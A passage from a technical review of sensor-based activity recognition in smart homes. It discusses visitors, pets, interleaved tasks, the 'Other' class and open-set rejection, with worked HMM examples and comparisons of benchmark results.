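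Kröse and colleagues tried to detect visits with naive Bayes and a hidden Markov model, because they consider activity recognition unreliable while visitors are present. They collected data for two months in a supervisor's office, with a video camera to record the actual visits. Office visitors don't cook lunch or help someone shower, as visitors to an older person's home might, so the test is a poor guide to error rates in such a home.

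The recording of the older couple's flat, a real home, includes two people who were probably visitors. One caused 1,202 events, about 2% of the total. sMRT found 71% of them, and 85% of the events it assigned to this person were correct. The other caused only 11 events. sMRT and the simpler neighbouring-sensor tracker found none of these, while a third tracker found about eight.

These figures come from matching tracks to people with the correct answers available, so they don't show how often a live system would report a visitor who wasn't there. False alarms could easily outnumber real detections because visits are rare. If visitors are present 3% of the time, and a detector flags 90% of that time and 5% of the rest, a visitor would be present for only about 36% of the flagged time. Discarding all the flagged time would still be sensible when tracking cooking habits over months, because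 it would lose only about 5% of the time the resident is alone.

Larger groups are even harder to handle. *A Multi-Resident Number Estimation Method for Smart Homes* notes that activity-recognition studies that could also count people typically use many sensors and cover no more than two residents. Residents can wear devices that identify them, which *MICAR* lists among the main approaches to shared homes, but visitors are unlikely to be wearing them.

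### Pets

Wang and Cook mention that a pet can trigger ambient sensors and so turn a single-resident home into one with several occupants. They don't report an error rate for pets, and there is none from the other tracking tests described here. There is therefore much less evidence about pets than about visitors, and any estimate of how much a dog reduces accuracy would be a guess.

CASAS lists a dog as an occupant of both the Milan and Cairo homes, which are among the usual benchmarks. The dogs may have triggered some of the recorded motion events, while the labels describe what the people were doing. A model trained in Milan could learn that movement elsewhere in the home is normal while the resident sleeps. In a home without a dog, the same movement might mean that the resident has got up. The dog could explain part of the drop in performance between Milan and Aruba, but the two homes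 differ in too many other ways to tell.

Chen and colleagues tested something loosely similar by adding random events, belonging to nobody, to the CASAS data. Accuracy barely changed with 1% added noise, but it fell from 0.757 to 0.701 with 5%. With 10%, it fell to 0.581, about the same as assigning every event to one person. At that level, the model filtered out about half the false events, but also 11% of the real ones. A dog might be harder to filter out than random noise, because it triggers neighbouring sensors in a plausible order as it walks from room to room.

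Burglar-alarm makers sell "pet-immune" motion detectors, which typically ignore small heat sources or movement near the floor. These are less suitable for activity recognition because many CASAS detectors point straight down from the ceiling and can't exclude the floor without excluding the person below. A detector that ignores movement near the floor could also miss someone crawling after a fall, and a cat on the kitchen counter may still set it off. Pets should affect door contacts and appliance plugs less, since few pets open the fridge or turn on the stove, but a dog on the bed can trigger a pressure mat.

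Researchers could measure the problem with fairly little effort by using motion events recorded while the owner is out and the dog is at home. The dog causes all of these events, so nobody has to label them. Researchers could then add them to recordings from a home without a pet to see how far accuracy falls.

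## Interleaved and concurrent activities

Even when someone lives alone, without visitors or pets, events from different tasks can be mixed together. She may leave the porridge to answer the phone and then return to it, which makes the two tasks *interleaved*, or she may stir while she talks, which makes them *concurrent*. Most recognizers give each window or event a single activity label, so they can't fully label concurrent tasks. They can label interleaved tasks correctly, but an ordinary hidden Markov model keeps no record of the paused one. Methods that do keep a record have done well in small tests, but all of those tests were in the home that supplied the training data.

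### What a phone call does to a hidden Markov model

Suppose an HMM models three activities: cooking, washing up and talking on the phone. The resident starts making porridge, takes a call and then runs the kitchen tap to add water. The numbers below are invented.

| No. | Event | Correct label | HMM's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fridge door OPEN | cooking | cooking |
| 2 | stove plug ON | cooking | cooking |
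| 3 | phone lifted | phone | phone |
| 4 | phone replaced | phone | phone |
| 5 | kitchen tap ON | cooking | washing up |

In the training data, a phone event is followed by cooking 25% of the time and by washing up 25% of the time. The tap accounts for 20% of events during cooking and 50% during washing up. At event 5, cooking scores 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 and washing up scores 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125, so the model picks washing up.

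Without the call, the tap would have come straight after the stove plug. If cooking continues from one event to the next 80% of the time and gives way to washing up 10% of the time, cooking scores 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 and washing up 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05. The call changes the answer because an HMM predicts each activity only from the one before it, so once the latest activity is "phone", the earlier ones make no difference. The model's state doesn't include the pan still on the stove. If the stove plug sends another message next, a program that labels the whole sequence afterwards may correct the tap to "cooking", but a live system would already have reported washing up.

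An engineer could add states such as "on the phone with cooking paused", but eight tasks would require 8 × 2⁷ = 1,024 states, because each of the seven tasks not being performed may or may not be paused. Most of these states would hardly ever occur in the training data.

### Storing the last step of each task

Modayil, Bai and Kautz (2008), in *Improving the Recognition of Interleaved Activities*, store the most recent event from every task as part of the state. After event 4, the state of their *interleaved HMM* would be: on the phone, last cooking event "stove plug", last washing-up event "none". The probability of the next step is

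$$P(a', l' \mid a, l) = P(a' \mid a)\;P(l'[a'] \mid l[a'], a')$$

where $a$ is the current activity, $l[a]$ is the last event stored for it, and the primes mark the values after the new event. The records of all the other tasks stay as they were.

Suppose the tap follows the stove plug 40% of the time during cooking. Washing up starts with the tap only 10% of the time, because the resident usually gets her gloves from a cupboard first. Cooking now scores 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 and washing up scores 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, so the model correctly returns to cooking.

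The difficulty is the number of possible states, which is about 10¹⁹ with 11 activities and 43 kinds of object. At every step, Modayil and colleagues keep only one set of records for each possible current activity and discard the rest. On real data, the stored event for the activity being resumed was correct at 87% of the switches between activities.

They first tested the idea on simulated data, in which a person makes a stir-fry and then a jelly dessert. Each dish involves five minutes of stirring with the same spoon, and the person stops every minute for a drink of water. After each drink, an ordinary HMM cannot determine which dish the person is stirring. It labelled 66% of the data correctly, while the interleaved HMM labelled 100% correctly.

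The real data came from *Fine-Grained Activity Recognition by Aggregating Abstract Object Usage* (Patterson, Fox and colleagues, 2005) and were collected with a glove that detects radio tags on objects. The data cover 11 morning activities over ten days, with a switch between activities every 74 seconds on average. The interleaved HMM cut the error rate from 4.5% to 1.2%. Its error rate was 2.9% when it had to label each reading as it arrived, without using later ones.

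An ordinary HMM did well here too, probably because many of the objects are enough to identify the activity. A program that labelled each object with its most likely activity, ignoring the order, was right 86.6% of the time. A ceiling detector in a kitchen provides much less information about the task, so a record of paused tasks could help more in a home with only ambient sensors, although the record would also be wrong more often.

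*Modeling interleaved hidden processes* (2008) uses a similar idea, in which several hidden processes take turns producing the events. Finding the best explanation exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so this model also relies on an approximation.

### Linking distant events and ignoring the gaps

Hu and Yang (2008), in *CIGAR*, used a *skip-chain* conditional random field. As well as the usual clues about neighbouring labels, it has clues that connect labels further apart:

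$$P(a \mid x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_t\sum_k w_k f_k(a_{t-1},a_t,x,t) + \sum_{(i,j)}\sum_k m_k g_k(a_i,a_j,x)\Big)$$

Each pair $(i,j)$ consists of two events that probably belong to the same task, and $m_k$ is the weight of a long-distance clue $g_k$. In the example, a link between the stove plug and the tap would let the model combine the evidence for cooking from before and after the phone call. The links make the calculation slower, and the model needs a rule for choosing which events to connect.

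Hu and Yang then adjust the results with a *goal graph*, which records which goals people tend to pursue together. In a simplified version with two goals, the program would look for the probabilities $p$ and $q$ that minimize

$$(p-\hat p)^2 + (q-\hat q)^2 + s\,(p-q)^2$$

where $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ are the original estimates and $s$ is the strength of the connection. Suppose the estimates are 0.90 for cooking and 0.40 for listening to the radio, and $s$ is 1. The adjusted values are 0.73 and 0.57, so the program now reports both. That is helpful if the resident likes the radio on while she cooks. In the home of someone who cooks in silence, the graph would push the program towards reporting a radio that isn't on.

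Gu and colleagues (2009), in *epSICAR*, used *emerging patterns*, which are sets of clues that are much more common in one activity than in the others. The strength of a set $X$ is its growth rate:

$$\text{growth rate} = \frac{\text{share of this activity's examples that contain } X}{\text{share of other examples that contain } X}$$

If the fridge door and the stove plug both occur in 60% of cooking examples and 2% of the rest, the pattern's growth rate is 30. A phone call between the two events doesn't matter, because the pattern ignores order and gaps. Gu and colleagues could therefore learn their patterns from activities performed one at a time and apply them to interleaved and concurrent ones. They didn't need to record every way two tasks might be mixed. The disadvantage is that the patterns leave out the order of events, which is sometimes the best evidence, as with the stirring.

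### More than one label at a time

To recognize someone stirring while she talks, the program must be able to return both activities. It can treat every combination as a separate label, but eight activities have 256 combinations. A *multi-label* model instead outputs yes or no for each activity, so eight outputs cover all 256. The model may output combinations that make no sense, such as sleeping and sweeping, unless something like a goal graph connects the outputs.

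Modayil and colleagues didn't think they needed to model concurrent activities, because an object near someone's hand is rarely part of two activities at once. That is reasonable for a sensor glove, but a motion detector over the stove responds the same way whether someone is stirring, talking or doing both.

Training data is the bigger obstacle. The ARAS residents, for example, marked only the dominant activity, so a multi-label model trained on their recordings would learn to label a person who was cooking and talking as only cooking.

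### Twenty volunteers and eight tasks

Singla (2009), in *Activity recognition in complex smart environment settings*, tested Markov models and HMMs on separate, interleaved and two-resident activities in one CASAS flat. Singla, Cook and Schmitter-Edgecombe also published a study of interleaving with 20 volunteers. According to a patent application by Cook and Rashidi (2013), *Systems and Methods for Adaptive Smart Environment Automation*, each volunteer came to the flat alone and did eight tasks in a fixed order, then did them again, mixing them in whatever way seemed efficient.

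| Task | Average minutes | Average sensor events |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a medicine dispenser | 3.5 | 31 |
| Watching a DVD | 7 | 59 |
| Watering plants | 1.5 | 71 |
| Talking on the phone | 2 | 31 |
| Writing a birthday card | 4 | 56 |
| Making noodle soup | 5.5 | 96 |
| Sweeping and dusting | 4 | 118 |
| Choosing an outfit | 1.5 | 34 |

On the interleaved tasks, naive Bayes reached an average accuracy of 66.08% and an HMM 71.01%. The HMM did best with windows of 57 events, close to the average task length of 62. That window size may not suit a home such as Kyoto7, where a typical activity produces far more events.

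A companion study had 40 volunteers work in pairs on 15 tasks, some with planned interruptions. One participant had to stop filling the medicine dispenser to help move a couch. A single HMM identified both the person and the task with 60.60% accuracy. A separate HMM for each person reached 73.15% but needed events sorted by hand. The single HMM recognized one participant's magazine reading 94.38% of the time but the other's table setting only 21.21% of the time. Cook and Rashidi attribute the low accuracy to the few events that quick tasks produce.

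Ross and Kelleher (2013), in *Accuracy and Timeliness in ML Based Activity Recognition*, tested HMMs on two of these scripted recordings. Accuracy was 80.3% when people did five tasks one after another and 44.5% when they interleaved eight. The larger number of tasks must explain some of that drop, but a score that corrects for lucky guesses also fell, from 0.742 to 0.346. When the HMMs eventually labeled a performance correctly, they settled on that label after about 20% of the events in the sequential recording and 41% in the interleaved one. A reminder system that needs 41% of a task's events to recognize it may well give its prompt too late.

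Ross and Kelleher scored only 44.5% on the same data on which Singla and colleagues scored 71%. Ross and Kelleher trained a separate HMM on the steps of each task, whereas Singla's group used a single HMM with one state per task. A single model can learn that consecutive events usually belong to the same task, which probably helped Singla's group, but the two studies also tested their models differently.

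Scripting makes recognition easier. Everyone did the same eight tasks, with the watering can in the same closet and the DVD on the same shelf, and nobody did anything else. Even the "free" task order was constrained, because the caller asked about the DVD. However, the volunteers were trying to be efficient and did all eight tasks in about half an hour, which may have produced more switching than an ordinary morning. The study is a reasonable test of whether a model can cope with interruptions, but 71% is not a good estimate of the model's accuracy in someone's home.

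Cook and Rashidi also tried to discover the tasks without labels. Their software looks for sequences that recur even when other events interrupt them or the order varies. It found groups matching the original tasks in 87.5% of the interleaved recordings, compared with 76% in an earlier experiment with five separate tasks. They set the number of groups in advance, which they knew only because they had written the script.

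### Finding where one activity ends

Recognizers that work on windows also have trouble with switches between tasks, as the raw-stream tests showed. Longer windows are more likely to contain a switch. *MARAuder's Map* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2025) reports that in data from the Milan home, about 17% of 20-event windows and about 44% of 80-event windows contained more than one activity. But a short window may contain too little information to identify any activity.

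*Change-point detection* tries to cut the stream where behaviour changes, without first working out what the behaviour is. Aminikhanghahi and Cook, in *Enhancing Activity Recognition using CPD-based Activity Segmentation*, compare features of the stream, such as the time of day and the count for each sensor, just before and just after each event. Their score is

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i)\Big)$$

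where $g(x_i)$ estimates how likely the features $x_i$ were before the event, relative to after it. If nothing has changed, the ratio is about 1 and the score about 0. If the new features would have been only a fifth as likely before, the score is 0.8. The program marks a boundary where the score peaks above 0.3. It has to wait for two more events to do this, or about 40 seconds at the average rate in their recordings.

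The method was tested in 29 flats, each with one resident aged 75 or over. In the median home, it found at least 88% of the true boundaries to within ten seconds, with a false-positive rate of almost 12%. The average home had about 344,000 events but only about 4,400 labelled activities, so at most about 8,900 events were boundaries. If the 12% applies to all the other events, the method marked roughly five false boundaries for every true one.

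The team then used the boundaries in three ways and compared the results with ordinary windows, using the rolling four-day training periods described earlier.

| Method | Median accuracy | When the label arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed windows | 63.3% | at once |
| Fixed windows plus features since the last boundary | 67.1% | after two more events |
| Most common window label between two boundaries | 50.6% | after the activity ends |
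| One label from the features of the whole segment | 68.1% | after the activity ends |

Labelling whole segments improved accuracy by almost 5 points, but fixed windows with a few extra features achieved all but about one point of that gain. The extra point is hardly worth the delay in live use, because the recognizer can label a segment only after it ends. One resident slept for about five hours at a time, so the recognizer would label her sleep only after she woke up. Labelling whole segments also reduced accuracy for short activities, such as leaving home or going from bed to the toilet.

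These gains are all small compared with the effect of the choice of test. With ordinary cross-validation, the fixed-window method averaged 97.5% in the same 29 homes.

In the example of the interrupted porridge, perfect boundaries would divide the stream into cooking, phone call and cooking again. But the features for the last piece describe only that piece and the phone call before it, so the program would still need something like Modayil and colleagues' stored events to connect the two pieces of cooking.

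### MARAuder's Map

*MARAuder's Map* leaves the mixed windows as they are and tries to learn which of their events matter. It draws each sensor event as a dot on the home's floor plan, as LastAct does, and an image-recognition network turns each drawing into a list of numbers. The model adds the time of day and the day of the week, and an LSTM processes the sequence. An *attention* layer then gives every step a weight $\alpha_t$ and combines the LSTM's outputs $h_t$ into one summary:

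$$c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

Each window takes the label of its last event, so the model can learn to give little weight to events before the switch between activities. The table shows F1 on windows that contain more than one activity. TCN, a convolutional network, is the strongest of the older models on the full test sets.

| Home | DeepCASAS | TCN | MARAuder's Map |
|---|---|---|---|
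| Milan | 61.3% | 63.7% | 83.9% |
| Kyoto7 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 91.5% |
| Aruba | 70.1% | 77.1% | 85.0% |

Removing attention lowered F1 on Milan's mixed windows only from 83.9% to 82.4%, so most of the advantage over the older models must come from the floor plan and the rest of the design.

The scores are probably too high. In Milan, adding the month and the day of the month raised the model's accuracy from 90.0% to 92.6%, as much as adding the weekday and the hour. The hour should help, since the resident took her morning medicines between 7 and 10. But the Milan recording covers only a few months, so the date mostly identifies a single day, which shouldn't help the model with days it hasn't trained on. The most likely explanation is that windows from the same days appeared in both the training and test data. All the models also did best when neighbouring windows overlapped by 90%. Liu, You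 and colleagues attribute this to denser sampling, but near-copies of training windows in the test data would have the same effect. DeepCASAS also reached an F1 of 63.8% on the full Milan test set here, far above its result in LastAct's raw-stream test.

### New people and new homes

People have their own habits about the order in which they do things and what they will interrupt to answer the phone. A model that relies on these habits could easily do worse with a new resident than a model that ignores them. All the results above come from homes that were also in the training data. Modayil and colleagues trained and tested on days from the same ten-day recording, and the CASAS volunteers all used the same flat. Aminikhanghahi and Cook trained a new classifier for each of their 29 homes. Liu, You and colleagues leave generalization across homes to future work.

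There is slightly more evidence about new people. In Ross and Kelleher's sequential recording, 24 people did each task once, and the team left each performance out of the training data when testing on it. The HMM for hand washing, for example, was therefore trained only on other people's hand washing. Average accuracy was still 80.3%. The interleaved result of 44.5% is harder to interpret as a test on new people, because those volunteers had already done every task separately, and those runs may have been in the training data.

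The change-point detector should be easier to move to a new home than the interleaved HMM. It doesn't need activity labels, and its developers recommend the same threshold for ambient sensors in general, so it could probably be used straight away. For 11 activities and 43 objects, the interleaved HMM has 121 probabilities for switching between activities and about 20,000 for the order of objects within them. A resident who puts the saucepan on before getting out the oatmeal would contradict some of those 20,000, which is one reason to write activity models from general knowledge instead. But Modayil and colleagues' model had an error rate of only 3.7% after a single day of training, so relabelling one morning in each new home might be enough if the resident is willing to wear the glove.

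The scripted tasks would also make it easy to test a recognizer in a new home. Researchers could set up the same eight tasks in a second flat with a different floor plan, invite some of the original volunteers and some new ones, and have results within a few weeks.

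## Behaviour that fits none of the labels

People spend much of the day doing things that no label covers. In the Aruba and Milan recordings, nearly half of the stretches of activity are labelled "Other". A program that always answered "Other" would equal or beat DeepCASAS's accuracy in all nine cross-home transfers where the published counts allow a comparison. Several methods can detect behaviour that fits no label, but the most thorough recent test of them on ambient sensors didn't include an unseen home.

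### How common "Other" is

*Self-supervised New Activity Detection in Sensor-based Smart Environments* (Kim and Lee, 2024) cites a US time-use survey that distinguishes more than 462 daily activities. Aruba's annotators used eleven activity labels. Ironing, watering plants and looking for a pair of glasses all go under "Other", along with walking between rooms and anything the annotator forgot to label.

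By Thukral and colleagues' counts, "Other" accounts for 6,354 of Aruba's 12,831 stretches (49.5%) and 1,943 of Milan's 4,253 (45.7%). If its share is $p$, a program that always answers "Other" has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$ on that class, and scores zero on every other class. This gives

$$\text{accuracy} = p, \qquad \text{weighted } F_1 = \frac{2p^2}{1+p}$$

In Aruba, the program would have an accuracy of 49.5%, a weighted F1 of 32.8% and a macro F1 of 5.5%. In Milan, the figures would be 45.7%, 28.7% and 3.9%. DeepCASAS scores far higher in a home it was trained in.

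### Always answering "Other" in a new home

Preparing two homes for a cross-home test changes the share of "Other", because translating their labels into Thukral and colleagues' common list moves some named activities into "Other". In Cairo, for example, waking up and wandering at night account for 172 of the 748 "Other" stretches.

Restricting the test to shared labels affects some pairs of homes much more. Cairo has no label for relaxing or cooking, which are Aruba's two most common named activities. In a test between these homes, leaving out those two activities alone removes 4,525 of Aruba's stretches, and "Other" rises from 49.5% of the Aruba data to 81% of what remains.

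The table compares the accuracies Thukral and colleagues report with the accuracy of always answering "Other", calculated from the published counts. The last column gives the accuracy of the best of their four TDOST versions for each transfer.

| Trained on → tested on | Always "Other" | DeepCASAS | Best TDOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aruba → Milan | 58.4% | 50.5% | 75.8% |
| Milan → Aruba | 51.3% | 37.4% | 77.2% |
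| Cairo → Aruba | 80.8% | 65.9% | 77.9% |
| Cairo → Milan | 78.8% | 68.9% | 68.0% |
| Kyoto7 → Aruba | 54.3% | 39.6% | 50.8% |
| Kyoto7 → Milan | 62.5% | 62.6% | 59.8% |
| Aruba → Cairo | 66.1% | 50.9% | 66.4% |
| Milan → Cairo | 63.6% | 34.6% | 57.9% |
| Kyoto7 → Cairo | 79.9% | 49.2% | 73.6% |

The three transfers into Kyoto7 are missing because the published counts for that home don't include its unlabelled stretches.

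TDOST clearly beats always giving the same answer only when transferring between Aruba and Milan. Its 77.9% from Cairo to Aruba is lower than a constant answer would score, even though it looks like the best result in the table. From Aruba to Cairo, the simplest TDOST version has an accuracy of 65.7% and a weighted F1 of 53.1%. Always answering "Other" would give 66.1% and 52.6%, so the model probably gave that answer almost every time.

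Accuracy can also understate a recognizer's success. When DeepCASAS is trained on Kyoto7 and tested on Milan, it is only as accurate as a baseline that always gives the same answer. But its weighted F1 is 62.5%, compared with 48.1% for the baseline, so it must have recognized some named activities.

These baselines assume that the test data had the same mix of labels as the published counts. Thukral and colleagues found that a different sentence encoder improved the simplest version's accuracy by an average of 8.6%, which might lift a few more transfers above the baseline. Cross-home accuracy is still hard to interpret without this comparison, which takes one line to report.

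### A different mixture in every home

"Other" isn't one activity. It is a mixture of unnamed behaviours $b_j$, each with its own share $\pi_j$:

$$P(x \mid \text{Other}) = \sum_j \pi_j\,P(x \mid b_j)$$

The behaviours labelled "Other" and their proportions differ from home to home, so a boundary between "Other" and cooking that works in one home can be wrong in another.

Suppose that in homes A and B, half of all time windows are labelled "Other", 12% are labelled "cooking", and 90% of cooking windows contain kitchen motion. The resident of home A rarely enters the kitchen except to cook, so only 10% of her "Other" windows contain kitchen motion. For a window with kitchen motion, "cooking" scores 0.12 × 0.90 = 0.108 and "Other" scores 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05. A model trained in home A therefore correctly learns to label such windows "cooking".

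The resident of home B does crosswords at the kitchen table, and 40% of her "Other" windows contain kitchen motion. "Other" should now score 0.20, but the model still gives it 0.05 and labels the crosswords as cooking. If no other activity takes place in the kitchen, only about 35% of its cooking labels are correct. Correcting for how common each activity is, which fixed the error with Monday's dinner in the earlier example, doesn't help because the frequencies are the same in both homes. More examples of cooking wouldn't help either, because the model has already learned the correct sensor pattern for cooking.

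The same behaviour can also have its own label in one home and not in another. Milan has 636 stretches labelled "guest bathroom" or "master bathroom". Aruba's only bathroom label covers trips there from bed, so daytime visits presumably count as "Other". In Cairo, "Other" includes waking up, while in Kyoto7 it includes studying and washing the bathtub.

Even a small difference in how an activity is defined can move behaviour into the "Other" class, also called the NULL class. *Exploring the Impact of the NULL Class on In-the-Wild Human Activity Recognition* describes a participant who used an electric toothbrush. The researchers counted this brushing as "nothing" because an electric toothbrush doesn't require the same movements as a manual one.

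### Dropping, training or rejecting

Researchers treat "Other" in three main ways, and which one they choose can affect the score more than the model does. Suppose a test has 500 windows of named activities and 500 of "Other", and a recognizer that can only return named activities labels 400 of the first group correctly. Its accuracy is 80% if the "Other" windows are left out of the score and 40% if they are included.

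The recognizer scores 80% (400 out of 500) if the researcher drops "Other" from the test, but only 40% if the class stays in, because it wrongly labels every "Other" window as an activity. Bouchabou and colleagues report that some researchers remove the class from training but keep it in the test to make the test more realistic. They also cite a comparison by Yala and colleagues in which including or excluding "Other" strongly affected the results.

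*Thou Shalt Not Prompt* leaves out the "Other" class, and its method always picks the closest named activity. Its 71% accuracy on Aruba therefore covers only the named activities. On the whole Aruba recording, with "Other" included, the method would score about 36%, less than the 49.5% that always answering "Other" would score.

Another option is to train the recognizer on "Other" as an ordinary class. If, out of 1,000 windows, it correctly labels 350 of named activities and 400 of "Other", it scores 75%. This approach can work well in the home that supplied the training data, although Tello and colleagues' model struggled with "Other" even on new days in the same home.

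*Activity Learning as a Foundation for Security Monitoring in Smart Homes* calls the "Other" class a "potentially boundless" combination of activities and uses clustering to split it into smaller classes before training. If the recognizer picks any of these, the system reports "Other". To see why this may help, suppose that half the "Other" windows are bathroom visits and half are trips along the hall. Bathroom motion appears in 90% of the bathroom visits and 10% of the hall trips, while hall motion appears in 10% of the bathroom visits and 90% of the hall trips. Each sensor therefore appears in half the windows overall, so a naive Bayes model with a single "Other" class calculates the probability of both appearing together as 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. With two smaller classes, it calculates the correct figure, 9%. But the smaller classes still describe one home's unnamed behaviour.

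The remaining option is *open-set recognition*, in which the model learns only the named activities and can reject a window that matches none of them. In principle, this suits a new home better, because the model doesn't need training examples of that home's "Other" behaviour.

### Thresholds, distances and density

The simplest rule is to reject a window if the most likely activity has a probability below some threshold. The table shows the same invented recognizer at three settings.

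| Minimum probability | Named windows labelled correctly | Named windows rejected | "Other" windows given a false activity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 400 | 0 | 500 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 370 | 70 | 250 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 240 | 245 | 70 | 67% |

The strictest setting has the highest accuracy even though it misses more than half of the named activities. It may suit a study of cooking habits over several months, which can tolerate missed meals if the share missed stays about the same each month. It would be a poor choice for monitoring medicines, because whenever the recognizer rejects an instance of someone taking a pill, the person appears to have skipped it.

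Probabilities are also an unreliable sign of unfamiliar behaviour. A classifier without an "Other" class divides all of the probability among the named activities. If cooking is the only one that takes place in the kitchen, the classifier might assign a 95% probability of cooking to someone doing a crossword at the kitchen table. It compares cooking only with the other named activities, such as sleeping and relaxing, and cooking is the best match among them.

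Distance methods avoid this comparison. They turn each window into a point $z(x)$, find a centre $\mu_a$ for each named activity, and reject the window if even the nearest centre is too far away:

$$\min_a \lVert z(x)-\mu_a\rVert > r$$

Density methods estimate how often windows like this one occurred among the named activities, and reject the window if the estimate is too low:

$$\sum_a P(a)\,P(x \mid a) < \varepsilon$$

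This can wrongly reject rare activities. Taking medicine has a low $P(a)$, so even a typical example may fall below the limit. Comparing each $P(x \mid a)$ with its own limit avoids this, but the program then needs enough examples of taking medicine to estimate what is typical.

Anomaly detectors use similar mathematics to find unusual behaviour, but behaviour that has no label can be routine, such as reading the newspaper every morning. The CASAS security system reports the most unusual 0.1% of its data, which its developers found was enough to catch most known anomalies without too many false alarms. "Other" makes up more than half of the data in the same homes.

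Distances and densities have a more basic weakness in a new home. Both measure how much a window differs from the source home's data, and ordinary cooking in the target home may differ a lot because the detectors are mounted in different places. The program would then reject the cooking as well as the crossword, and loosening the limit would make it accept both.

### Tests on ambient sensors

Kim and Lee's method, CLAN, learns only from named activities. It makes altered copies of each recorded activity, for example by reversing it or shuffling its parts. It then trains a network to place slightly altered copies close to the original and strongly altered ones far away. It does this for both the sequence of readings and the frequencies in that sequence. A new recording counts as familiar if it lies close to a training example and responds to the alterations as known activities do.

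In the harder of their two main tests, Kim and Lee trained on a random half of the activities and treated the other half as new. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random known activity as more familiar than a random new one. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Basis for rejecting an activity | CASAS | ARAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | boundary around the known data | 58.4% | 52.0% |
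| DeepSVDD | distance from a learned centre | 69.8% | 53.2% |
| Autoencoder | error in reconstructing the input | 54.4% | 51.3% |
| SimCLR | similarity to known examples | 82.3% | 74.9% |
| CLAN | similarity and reaction to alterations | 95.7% | 77.9% |

The CASAS result is very good, but the recording contains only 469 performances of 14 set tasks, such as packing a picnic basket. ARAS comes from ordinary life in a shared home, and the boundary, distance and reconstruction methods do little better than guessing on it. CLAN's balanced accuracy on ARAS is 71.5%. If it errs equally often on known and new activities, it rejects 28.5% of the known ones and accepts 28.5% of the new ones as known.

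The test is also easier than handling real "Other" data. For the new activities, Kim and Lee used named activities that they had left out of training, so each was a coherent piece of behaviour, such as having lunch. Real "Other" data also includes half-finished tasks and walks down the hall.

In a separate test, CLAN distinguished lunch from breakfast with an AUROC of 99.2% after training only on breakfast. Users may not want a system this sensitive, because if the label is "eating", it could reject the first lunch it encounters.

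Kim and Lee tested CLAN on new people but not in an unseen home, and their method assumes that training and test data come from the same set of sensors. In a recording of industrial packing work, performance fell by only about 2% on average for new people. The packers did the same job with the same sensors, so this result is little evidence of how well CLAN would work in a home with a new floor plan.

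Other recent methods are designed to make a rejection more informative. *Hi-OSCAR* (2025) arranges activities in a hierarchy and assigns an unknown one to the nearest group. A home system built this way might report "something in the kitchen", which is more useful to a nurse than "unknown". *RAG-HAR* (2025) uses a language model to propose a name for an activity missing from its database.

### Discovering new activities

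Rejected data can also be a source of new labels. Rashidi, Cook and Holder object to the assumption that everyone performs most or all of the standard activities. Someone who never cooks but spends hours tending her tomato plants needs a different list of activities. *Activity discovery* searches unlabelled data for recurring behaviour and groups it into new classes.

*Discovering Human Activities from Binary Data in Smart Homes* describes one procedure for finding activities in motion-detector data. It divides the recording into spans of time and finds frequent patterns within each day. It then clusters the patterns that recur on different days, merges similar ones and gives each cluster a name. To label a new span, it uses either the name of the closest cluster or a classifier trained on the clusters. The researchers tested this on recordings from two flats, one lasting seven months and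 the other three.

Cook, Krishnan and Rashidi (2013), in *Activity Discovery and Activity Recognition*, apply activity discovery to data that fits no predefined class. They report that splitting this data into learnable classes can also improve recognition of the predefined activities. This is plausible because a classifier can more easily distinguish cooking from several consistent patterns than from one large mixture.

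Someone still has to say what the clusters mean. In *DISCOVER*, experts label recurring patterns from each household. Bouchabou and colleagues suggest asking the resident, who could name a cluster such as "every day at four, twenty minutes on the balcony" in seconds. Naming clusters takes much less effort than keeping a diary, but behaviour that happens only once won't form a cluster and will stay in "Other".

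*Novel class discovery* uses the named activities to guide the clustering. *More Reliable Neighborhood Contrastive Learning for Novel Class Discovery* defines the task as one where the unlabelled data contains none of the known activities. Real "Other" data does contain some, because annotators miss some of the cooking, for example. A program that assumes it contains none could label the missed cooking as a new activity.

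### What shared labels leave out

A test that keeps only the labels two homes share leaves out behaviour the recognizer would encounter in use. For Cairo and Aruba, it drops 4,956 of Aruba's 12,831 stretches, but a recognizer trained in Cairo and installed in Aruba would receive them all. It has no label for relaxing or cooking, so the correct answer would be "Other" for 88% of the stretches in the home.

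Thukral and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a shared set of activities, but argue that this set covers the most relevant ones. That is reasonable for sleeping and working, but tests between Aruba and Milan leave out Milan's morning and evening medicines, which may matter more to a nurse than any other labelled activity. Thukral and colleagues suggest learning such activities from a few labelled examples in the target home.

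A more realistic test would keep the target home's unshared activities and count "Other" as the correct answer for them. It would also need to measure how many named activities the recognizer found and how many it falsely reported per day, because accuracy alone would reward a recognizer that always answered "Other". New unshared activities can also appear after installation. *Machine Learning for Human Activity Recognition* points out that residents are unlikely to keep to a predefined set of activities over a long period, so even if a recognizer has the right labels on its first day, residents may later do things that fit none of them.

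## Change over time in the same home

A recognizer can lose accuracy even in the home where it was trained, because the resident, the furniture and the sensors all change. Software can detect many of these changes by comparing recent data with older data, but the comparison often doesn't show whether the cause is a fault, a new habit or an illness. Regular updates improve recognizers in some tests, though there is little good evidence on how fast a recognizer gets worse without them.

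Suppose the resident of home A, from the earlier example with two dinners, hurts her back and starts eating on the sofa. Her dinner now sets off the kitchen and living-room detectors, and the model gives relaxing a probability of 72% and eating 1%. It made the same mistake with the resident of home B, but this time it was trained on her own data and every sensor works. The mistake happens because her routine no longer matches that data.

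### What each change does to the events

| Cause | Typical effect on the event stream |
|---|---|
| Seasons | Events shift with the daylight, and the garden door opens more in summer |
| Ageing | Longer gaps between rooms, and fewer events a day |
| Illness | More bathroom events at night, fewer in the kitchen |
| New furniture | The detector over the old armchair goes quiet and another gets busy |
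| New resident | More events, some in two rooms at once |
| Moved sensor | A familiar sensor name turns up next to different neighbours |
| Dead battery | One sensor stops sending |
| Stuck sensor | One sensor repeats a message, or a door stays "open" for days |
| Dropped messages | An ON without an OFF, or a walk that skips a room |

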